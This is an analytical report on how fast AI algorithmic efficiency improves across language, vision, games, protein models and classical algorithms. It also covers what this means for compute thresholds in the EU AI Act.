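The three fastest rates in the table are not independent. Providers charge the same per token whatever the subject, so subjects differ only in which models score high enough to count. GPT-4o is the first model and Microsoft's Phi-4 the last on all three lines, and the price fell about 60-fold between them in seven months. Epoch AI also warns that developers may have trained models to do well on these tests, a practice that seems to have become more common since 2024.

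### Why prices say little about training compute

The price of a token depends on how many parameters the model uses, what the chips cost and the provider's markup. The amount of training text affects training compute but not the token price. By the usual formula, halving the number of parameters and doubling the training text leaves training compute unchanged but halves the computation needed to produce each token.

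A fall in price can greatly exaggerate the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. Google's Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that matched its MMLU score, cost $0.13 in June 2024, about 460 times less. But Epoch AI estimates that Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than the usual estimate of about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Gemma is also the more capable model, so methods did improve.

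Developers have increasingly made this trade. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the ratio of training text to active parameters grew 3.1× a year from 2022 to 2025. Recent models were trained on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla formula recommends. This raises training compute to make the model cheaper to run, and a compute threshold counts only training compute.

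### Removing hardware and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from better methods. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token multiplied by the tokens the model used. This matters for reasoning models, which can charge little per token but produce many of them. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the main equation is:

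ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The middle term adjusts for performance, so β₂ measures how cost changes over time for models of the same ability. Cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have little reason to choose the others.

The researchers ran the same equation on open-weight models alone to remove the effect of competition. Any company can host these models, so rivals should already have pushed the price close to the cost of the chips. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys, to remove the effect of hardware. The ranges are 90% intervals.

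| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

The paper's estimate of about 3× a year for algorithmic progress comes from the last column. The hardware step mistakenly treats a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5× for science and 3.6× for mathematics, which is a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

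The competition step is harder to defend. It removes a factor of 2.5 in mathematics but only about 1.2 in science. Shrinking profit margins can't easily explain that difference, because providers don't set separate prices for the two subjects. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, perhaps by solving problems with fewer tokens, in which case the step removes real progress along with the margins. The agreement between 3.2× and 3.3× is therefore weak evidence that the two subjects improve at the same rate.

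The choice of models affects the estimates even more. When all open-weight models are included, not only those offering the best value, the hardware-adjusted rate is 1.9× a year for mathematics and 0.85× for science, which would mean that science tasks became slightly more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also design models for speed and other purposes, so the best-value models better show what the methods allow.

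Within a single subject, how fast costs fall also depends heavily on how good the model has to be. Among all models, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest band. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may lower costs more for high scores.

The 3× figure is close to the rate that researchers often quote for training compute, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two side by side. But they measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Tadepalli gives the 3.2× rate for science half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress. That makes sense for a model of how many AI researchers a company could run, but a regulator setting a training threshold has no similar reason to favour the science rate.

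### How long open-weight models take to catch up

A lag is the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. Regulators can use it to estimate directly how long they have before an ability becomes freely available. It is a poor measure of efficiency, because an open-weight model can catch up through better methods, more compute, distillation from the closed model, or a mixture of these.

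Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models at four months for January to May 2026, using the index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months.

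The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend analysis. At that rate, the average gap of 8 index points suggests a lag of nearly seven months, which is closer to the longer figure.

The real lag may be even longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies that host open-weight models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores and make the gap look larger. The newsletter Interconnects adds that these comparisons use simple test set-ups, not the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

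The most detailed public estimate for cyber tasks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts.

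AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long task.

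| Subject | Source | Lag | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | 4–6 months | January–May 2026 |
| Cyber | AISI | 6–10 months | January–September 2025 |
| Cyber | AISI | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | about 7 months | September 2026 |

These ranges overlap too much to show whether cyber abilities spread faster or slower than general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The shorter lag AISI found for 2026 may not last. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and the result for GLM-5.2 does not show how soon open-weight models will match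 them.

The cyber tests also show that prices are an unreliable measure of progress. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall in four months. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a fall from $12.50 to $0.28, or 45-fold in five months. As annual rates, these are about 15× and 9,000×. The second rate is so high mostly because DeepSeek charges much less than Anthropic, and it is not evidence that cyber methods became thousands of times more efficient.

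Where training compute is known, followers sometimes catch up using far less of it. Epoch AI's database lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and an index score of 148. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Another follower could have closed the same gap in the same time by using as much compute as OpenAI did, so we can't tell from the lag alone whether a follower needed less compute.

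### Separate scores for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI also calculates versions of its index from mathematics or software engineering benchmarks alone. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

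If a point means roughly the same on each scale, Astra's six-point difference between the two subjects equals about five months of recent frontier progress. Ability therefore grows unevenly within one model, and the pattern seems to reflect what each company works on. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general score predicts and worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

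These scores measure ability, not efficiency. Astra could lead in mathematics because OpenAI found better methods, or because it spent more of its training compute on mathematical problems. The index also rates each model relative to other language models, so it can't show whether the field advanced further in mathematics than in software engineering.

### Do subjects with checkable answers gain faster?

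A common explanation for uneven progress is that a program can check answers in some subjects, such as mathematics and coding, but can't check whether a short story is good. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens the attempts that succeeded. When a program can check a proof or run code, developers can train on a huge number of problems without paying people to grade the attempts.

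Ho and Berg think this explanation is probably right in direction, and the difference between Mock AIME and creative fiction fits it. But some of their own cases fit poorly. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, even though a program can easily measure how far a guessed location is from the true one. Reasoning models did improve on VPCT, which also relies on images, so weak image skills don't easily explain the GeoBench result. On AidanBench, which asks for varied and creative answers to open questions, o1 and two versions of the smaller o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

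The price data are a weak test of the explanation. Nearly all the benchmarks have checkable answers, including the multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The price of matching GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo fell faster there than in science. However, Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price analysis, so these rates mostly predate the training method in question.

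Gundlach and colleagues provide some indirect support. They compared how fast frontier scores rose with how fast scores rose when the cost of running the test was held constant. The frontier rate was 48% higher for GPQA Diamond, but only 14% higher for Mock AIME and 12% higher for SWE-bench Verified. Progress in mathematics and coding therefore depended less on higher spending per answer, which the researchers suggest may be due to reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin, because adjusting for cost made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond.

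Another possible cause is the effort AI companies have put into mathematics and programming, because success there is impressive and, for programming, profitable. With the same effort, AI might also improve quickly in subjects where answers are harder to check. Ho and Berg mention that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, included general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify.

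Set next to each other, the estimates give little support for a separate rate in each subject:

| Subject | Measure | Rate | Period | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | Pre-training compute that reasoning replaced | about 10×, once (1–100×) | 2024–2025 | Longer answers |
| General knowledge | Price per token | 9–36× a year | 2021–2025 | Smaller models trained on more text |
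| Science | Price per token | 42–860× a year | 2023–2025 | Level of performance and date |
| Mathematics | Price per token | 18–700× a year | 2023–2024 | Level of performance and date |
| Code | Price per token | 9–37× a year | 2023–2024 | Only two levels measured |
| Science | Cost of the test, hardware and competition removed | 3.2× a year (1.5–6.8) | 2024–2025 | Choice of models |
| Mathematics | Cost of the test, hardware and competition removed | 3.3× a year (1.4–7.9) | 2024–2025 | Competition step may remove real progress |
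| Software engineering | Cost of the test, hardware removed | 3.3× a year (0.5–23) | 2024–2025 | Only 13 data points |
| Cyber | Open-weight lag | 4–7 months | 2026 | Followers' compute and distillation |

*The Price of Progress* estimates that, before any correction, prices fell 11.7× a year for mathematics and 5.3× for science. The ratio of these rates is 2.2, with a 90% interval of about 0.7 to 6.7 if their errors are independent, so the two rates may not differ. The estimate for software engineering is slightly lower than for science, at 4.7×, but its interval is wide enough to include no progress. By comparison, the rates for high and low scores within science differ by a factor of 18.

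Reasoning training probably helped more with mathematics than with fiction or locating photographs, but it was a single advance, and Ho and Berg could express the gain in terms of compute for only three benchmarks. If reasoning training helps most where answers can be checked automatically, progress on cyber tasks should be fast, because a program can often test whether an attack worked. However, no published lag or price shows how fast the training compute needed for cyber tasks is falling, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

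## Evidence from vision, games, the sciences and classical computing

Image classifiers, game-playing programs and protein models each have their own training runs, so researchers can measure the compute used for each ability separately. Most of these measurements are now old. The main ones for vision end in 2019 and 2022, and those for games end in 2020.

### Two rates for image recognition

The usual test is ImageNet, a set of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 categories. Hernandez and Brown took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of the images. They retrained later designs from public code and calculated:

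compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed to match AlexNet

By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed half as much computation per pass through the data as AlexNet, and it needed 4 passes instead of 90.

More accurate designs did not always use compute more efficiently. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

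The figure of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4×. Other factors made the gain look smaller. Nobody had tuned the newer designs for such a low target, and the copy of AlexNet probably began training from better initial settings than the original. Raising the accuracy target barely changed the rate of progress. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, fell tenfold in four years, a halving time of 17 months.

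Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu got a faster rate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected 124 published models and fitted an equation in which accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the curves are multiplied, a model needs both enough compute and enough data to score well. Better methods halve the compute needed every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. With the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159, that is 0.67 years, or eight months. Refitting the equation on resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. At that average, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.4 to 8.

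The interval includes 16 months, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu still think the true figure is probably shorter than 16 months, for two reasons.

One possible explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and easy targets tend to make progress look slower, but this can't account for most of the gap. For models whose first guess is right 60% of the time, slightly below AlexNet's level, they estimate a halving time of 7.7 months, which is still half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. The target does matter at the top of the scale, where their estimate falls to 0.67 months for 88% accuracy.

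Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran old designs on modern software, which hides the gains from better chip libraries. Those libraries run the same number of operations faster, but they can still lower an estimate of compute. When a paper didn't give enough detail to count operations directly, Erdil and Besiroglu could multiply chip time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, often 30%. Software that uses more of the chip's capacity shortens the run, so this estimate falls even though the number of operations hasn't changed. If this explains part of the gap, the slower rate is the better guide for a threshold counted in FLOP.

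The fitted equation is also open to Whitfill's objection about selection. Hernandez and Brown avoid that problem by running the models themselves, but they measure only one or two levels of accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute most of the algorithmic gain to better use of compute and little to better use of data. The 2024 language study by Ho and colleagues seemed to show the reverse, but its split was too uncertain to be informative. Erdil and Besiroglu also divide each improvement among algorithms, compute and data, averaging over every order in which the three could have changed. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network, and compute for 29%. From ResNeXt-101 to the larger BiT-L, algorithms account for only 25% and compute for 50%.

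Some of the gains in vision also seem to depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989. Modern training techniques more than halved its errors without extra data or compute, but a miniature Vision Transformer, the image version of the Transformer, did poorly with the same small amount of compute.

Interest in this measurement faded. OpenAI invited researchers to submit more efficient ImageNet models to a public leaderboard, but forecasters in a 2022 tournament noticed that nobody had, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still used the 44-fold figure for 2012 to 2019. Neither rate is evidence of how fast vision models are improving in 2026.

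### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown also compared a few pairs of systems in other fields:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Fall in training compute | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | A rerun of OpenAI Five | 5× | 2 months |

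In the first translation result, Seq2Seq took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through, so the efficiency gain is 4 × 10^19 / (0.2 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61×.

That is about 4× a year, much faster than in vision, but it measures the gain from a single invention. Seq2Seq was an LSTM, the kind of network that Gundlach and colleagues compared with Transformers in much smaller runs. If their fitted lines stay straight at larger scales, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with 4 × 10^19 FLOP would be roughly 70×. This is close to the measured gain, which gives some support to the idea that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, though translation is a different task and the match could be a coincidence.

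The results for games are even less like a trend. In each case one company improved its own system over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown warn that these rates belong to a different regime from those for vision and translation. The original OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. The rerun trained only on the final version, so some of the fivefold saving came from not having to adapt to rule changes.

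A longer record exists for reinforcement learning, but it counts experience instead of compute. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, took training curves from published papers and read off how many samples each method needed to reach a fixed score. A sample is one step of play, in which the program sees the state of the game, acts and receives any reward. The number of samples needed halved in these times:

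- 10–18 months on a set of 57 Atari games
- 5–24 months on simulated movement tasks where the program receives exact positions
- 4–9 months on movement tasks where it sees only images

On Atari, progress was slower for harder targets. The halving time was 11 months for the score of DQN, the 2015 network that began this line of work, and 18 months for the score of C51, a stronger successor. In image recognition, progress was faster for harder targets, so there is no general rule for correcting a rate measured on an easy target.

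Sample efficiency can improve while compute efficiency gets worse. Dorner describes how researchers retuned Rainbow, an existing method, to learn from each sample many more times. It then needed less than a tenth as many samples but, according to one report, used 32 times as much compute on each. If it needed exactly a tenth as many, total compute would have roughly tripled. Dorner thinks the extra compute was usually much smaller, but he didn't measure it, so his rates can't be converted into FLOP.

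The trends were also short and uneven. Atari methods hardly improved in 2016. Dorner calculates that if the trend for one of the image-based tasks continued, a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which he considers almost certainly impossible.

The *International AI Safety Report* gave a combined figure of a tenfold efficiency gain every two to five years for image classification, game-playing and language. For games specifically, it reported that the number of training examples needed halved every 5 to 20 months. That figure measures data, not compute, so games should be left out when the combined range is used for a compute threshold.

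### Protein models and the limits of a compute measure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden or upcoming letters, much as a language model learns from text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as fitness prediction, which means predicting whether a mutation will stop a protein from working.

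ESM-2, whose largest version has 15 billion parameters, is a common standard for comparison. Several groups have matched it on some tasks with much smaller models:

| Smaller model | Compared with | What was equal | Difference in size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY, 350 million parameters | ESM-2, 15 billion | As good or better on some tasks | 43 times fewer parameters |
| A 67-million-parameter model, one day on one chip | An ESM model with 3 billion | Comparable fitness prediction | Over 15,000 times fewer chip-hours |
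| A 35-million-parameter model | ESM-2, 15 billion | Comparable prediction of amino acids | About 430 times fewer parameters |

The first row comes from *Is Bigger Always Better?*, an account by Mila, the Montreal institute that developed AMPLIFY with the drug company Amgen. The second comes from *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, and the third from *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024). None of these is a clean comparison of FLOP, because a parameter count does not measure how long a model trained, and a newer chip performs more operations per hour.

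It would be a mistake to turn the factor of 15,000 into an annual rate. Scores on some of these tasks seem to rise very little with compute, and a compute-equivalent gain stops making sense when that happens. Suppose that

score = a + k × log₁₀(compute)

and a new method raises the score by Δ at the same compute. The gain is then 10^(Δ/k). If the method adds 0.02 to the score and ten times more compute also adds 0.02, the gain is tenfold. If ten times more compute adds only 0.005, the same small improvement counts as a 10,000-fold gain. If more compute adds nothing, no amount of it would let the old method catch up, and the gain has no finite value. A huge factor can therefore mean that the large model had wasted most of its compute on that task, and not that methods have improved by the same factor.

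The data may explain the flat scores. Mila points out that ESM-2 and similar models process data in a way that favours outliers and sequences that aren't real proteins. The AMPLIFY preprint, *Protein Language Models*, questions the assumption that public databases accurately represent which proteins work well. If the databases don't, a larger model can get better at predicting their contents without getting better at predicting fitness.

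Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested the effect of data directly by comparing 14 versions of AMPLIFY with the same design, each trained on the contents of a protein database in a different year from 2011 to 2024. They checked the models' predictions against 213 sets of laboratory measurements of mutations. Agreement fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained about a billion sequences, and the average correlation in the best year was only 0.38. The AMPLIFY team trained each version only once, so some of the variation between years could be chance.

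Spinner and colleagues don't conclude that protein models have reached a ceiling. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 in the later models. But laboratory results helped much more than extra sequences. The team fitted a simple statistical model to some of the measurements in each set, using AMPLIFY's internal representation of each protein. The average correlation for the remaining measurements was 0.52 when the model was fitted to 10% of the set and about 0.675 when it was fitted to 80%. Fitting such a model takes almost no compute, so a compute threshold would miss the laboratory measurements, the input that mattered most.

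Other researchers think larger training runs are still worthwhile. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes protein models as undertrained and cites the ESM series, which improved as it grew. For *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. They found diminishing returns and over-fitting on the standard database, but adding sequences from environmental samples reduced both problems. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because prediction error on protein sequences may keep falling with scale even when accuracy on a particular biological task does not improve.

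This matters for the lower US threshold that once applied to models trained on biological sequences. A single A100 can perform at most 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. If a model trained with that little compute can match a large one at some task, no plausible schedule of threshold updates would bring it within scope, and regulators would have to look at the data or the task instead.

None of these papers estimates an annual rate for protein models. They also lack a set of matched comparisons from which to calculate one for protein structure prediction, genome models or weather forecasting. When Ho and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2024, they found few studies of algorithmic progress in machine learning, and the main ones they described were about vision.

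Weather forecasting looks like the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can score every model against the same past weather. They would also need each model's training compute, including the compute used by any older weather model whose output it learned from. Until someone does this, a regulator has no measured rate of algorithmic progress for these fields and shouldn't borrow one from language models without saying so.

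### Solvers and textbook algorithms

Computer scientists have a much longer record of making ordinary programs faster. It shows how much rates of improvement can differ between problems, though it doesn't measure the training of neural networks.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess and Go programs, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, some forms of machine learning, SAT solvers, and mixed integer programming. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, and they usually came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

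The data were noisy, and some estimates required a lot of judgement. Hernandez and Brown explain that, for chess and Go, Grace estimated how much stronger a program becomes when hardware speed doubles, then attributed the rest of its improvement to software. She considered her figures optimistic because problems that improve quickly attract attention. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that mixed integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much.

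Two later measurements of that field show how much the measured rate can depend on the test. Hernandez and Brown took results for 1,892 problems over 21 years and found that software alone doubled the speed every 13 months, or about 1.9× a year. The head of a company that sells such solvers had designed the test and run the analysis. A study by Koch and colleagues, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. It found that algorithms became about 50 times faster from 2001 to 2020, or roughly 1.2× a year. At the first rate, they would become several hundred thousand times faster over twenty years. The periods overlap only partly, so some of the difference could be a real slowdown.

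For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to avoid picking only famous successes. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% had improved at least as fast as hardware, and 14% had improved enormously.

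One of the largest gains was for the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The early method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and the modern one takes about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold improvement, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over the same period, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). The gain is smaller for shorter lists, at a million-fold for a thousand numbers. No method can need fewer than about n steps, because it must read every number.

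Sherry and Thompson cover algorithms that give exact answers. Machine learning finds approximate answers, and nobody knows the minimum compute that a given ability requires. Its efficiency might therefore improve more smoothly than a textbook algorithm's. But efficiency gains in ordinary computing differed by many orders of magnitude between problems, which is a reason to be careful with any rate taken from only a few fields.

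### Carrying a rate from one field to another

Forecasters often need a rate for abilities that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, first released in 2023, deals with this openly. It estimates when developers might have enough compute for AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. For the efficiency of such AI, it uses:

annual rate = rate in computer vision × domain transfer multiplier

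The model takes its rate of progress in vision from Erdil and Besiroglu and expresses it as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It then applies a multiplier to allow for faster or slower progress in the new field, with values drawn from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. The published specification implies a median multiplier of about 0.66, with an 80% interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.2. At the median, efficiency improves by 10^(0.4 × 0.66), or 1.8×, a year, so a tenfold gain takes nearly four years, compared with two and a half without the multiplier.

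The page's main text gives a starting rate of 0.4, but its appendix has a distribution centred on 0.55. That distribution exactly matches the range from an earlier staff poll that, according to the page, was replaced. With 0.55, the result is 2.3× a year.

Language models provide a partial test of the staff's forecast, since the main study of them appeared the following year. Its rate of roughly 3× a year implies a multiplier of about 1.2, near the upper end of their interval. Anson Ho's later guess of 10× a year implies 2.5, far outside the interval, but it includes post-training, which has no equivalent in the vision rate. Language seems to have progressed at least as fast as vision, whereas the staff had expected slower progress.

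Other forecasts made the transfer with less adjustment. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for both language and vision. To estimate how far efficiency could ever improve, it also uses a rough theoretical bound for ImageNet, which implies that developers could have trained one leading classifier with ten billion times less compute. It then sets a much lower limit of 100,000× for AI in general. The theory gives no reason to expect the same limit for language or science.

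Hadshar used forecasts about ImageNet as an input to Epoch AI's model. The tournament's superforecasters, who had strong forecasting records, expected progress of about 1.2–1.6× a year from 2024 to 2030. But some of the low forecasts assumed that work on ImageNet efficiency would stop. That assumption was reasonable because researchers had moved on to other problems, but it makes those forecasts a poor guide to progress in AI more broadly.

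The evidence supports using the multiplier to express uncertainty, but not setting it at 0.66 or any other particular value. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, the online companion to Sherry and Thompson's work, warns that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field of algorithms. Hernandez and Brown suspect that rates are similar among AI tasks that attract heavy investment and have clearly improved, but call this an open question. Applying the rate from one such task to another is defensible if the range is wide. There is little basis for applying it to a neglected task, or to one with scarce data, such as protein fitness.

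### Which differences are real

Comparisons between fields are most reliable when researchers used the same method in both. The best example is the fitted equation, which gives a halving time of nine months for vision and about eight months for language. Both uncertainty intervals are wide, so the estimates don't prove that the rates are equal, but they give no reason to use different rates. Most of the other gaps in the table could come from differences in the target, the unit or the choice of systems.

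| Field | Measure | Rate | Period | Real difference or method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | FLOP to match AlexNet | 1.7× a year | 2012–2019 | Method: one low target, with all designs rerun by the same team |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | FLOP, fitted equation | 2.5× a year (1.4–8×) | 2012–2022 | Method: published models, some compute inferred from chip time |
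| Language, for comparison (Ho and colleagues) | FLOP, fitted equation | about 3× a year | 2012–2023 | No clear difference from vision |
| Translation | FLOP, one pair of systems | about 4× a year | 2014–2017 | Possibly real, but due to one invention |
| Go | FLOP, one pair of systems | 8× in one year | 2017–2018 | Method: one company improving its own system |
| Dota 2 | FLOP, one pair of systems | 5× in two months | 2019 | Method: the rerun had a fixed version of the game |
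| Atari games | Samples | 1.6–2.3× a year | 2015–2020 | Method: samples, not compute |
| Simulated movement | Samples | 1.4–8× a year | up to 2020 | Method: samples, and short records |
| Protein fitness | Chip-hours, one pair of models | No rate; one gap of over 15,000× | – | Probably real: more compute helps little |
| Protein structure, genomes, weather | – | No rate found | – | Unknown |
| Mixed integer programming | Solving time on fixed hardware | 1.2× and 1.9× a year | 2001–2020, and 21 years to about 2012 | Mostly method, perhaps some slowdown |
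| Exact algorithms (Sherry and Thompson) | Steps for a fixed problem size | From none to a trillion-fold in total | Several decades | Real: the problems themselves differ |

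## What laws and company policies set, and how the numbers can be changed

None of these laws specifies a rate of efficiency progress. Their drafters set the thresholds at round powers of ten and, in most cases, gave someone the job of revising them. The EU's AI Act deals with the problem most directly, because it names better algorithms as a reason to change the threshold. But more than two years after the Act entered into force, the original threshold appears to be unchanged.

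### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Legally, a model is classified by its capabilities rather than its compute. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

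Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time and rejects a fixed level of capabilities. The Act therefore uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy for a changing standard. A model that matched the leading models in 2023 no longer matches them, even if it is as dangerous as it was then.

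A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because providers reserve chips long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could end up at 1.04 × 10^25. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because further training of the model also counts.

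### Exceptions above and below the threshold

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. To support this argument, the Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, data and training methods. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

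The Commission will not exempt a model with high-impact capabilities just because the provider has reduced its risks. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

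As algorithms improve, the Commission can use designation to cover capable models trained with little compute, but only if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Kimi K2 falls below the compute threshold and is more capable than GPT-4, but that no longer puts it among the leading models. On the Commission's reading, a model that matches a dangerous ability from two years ago may not qualify on capability. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, such as its number of users. Designation therefore works better for a new leading model trained with little compute than for older abilities that are spreading to other models.

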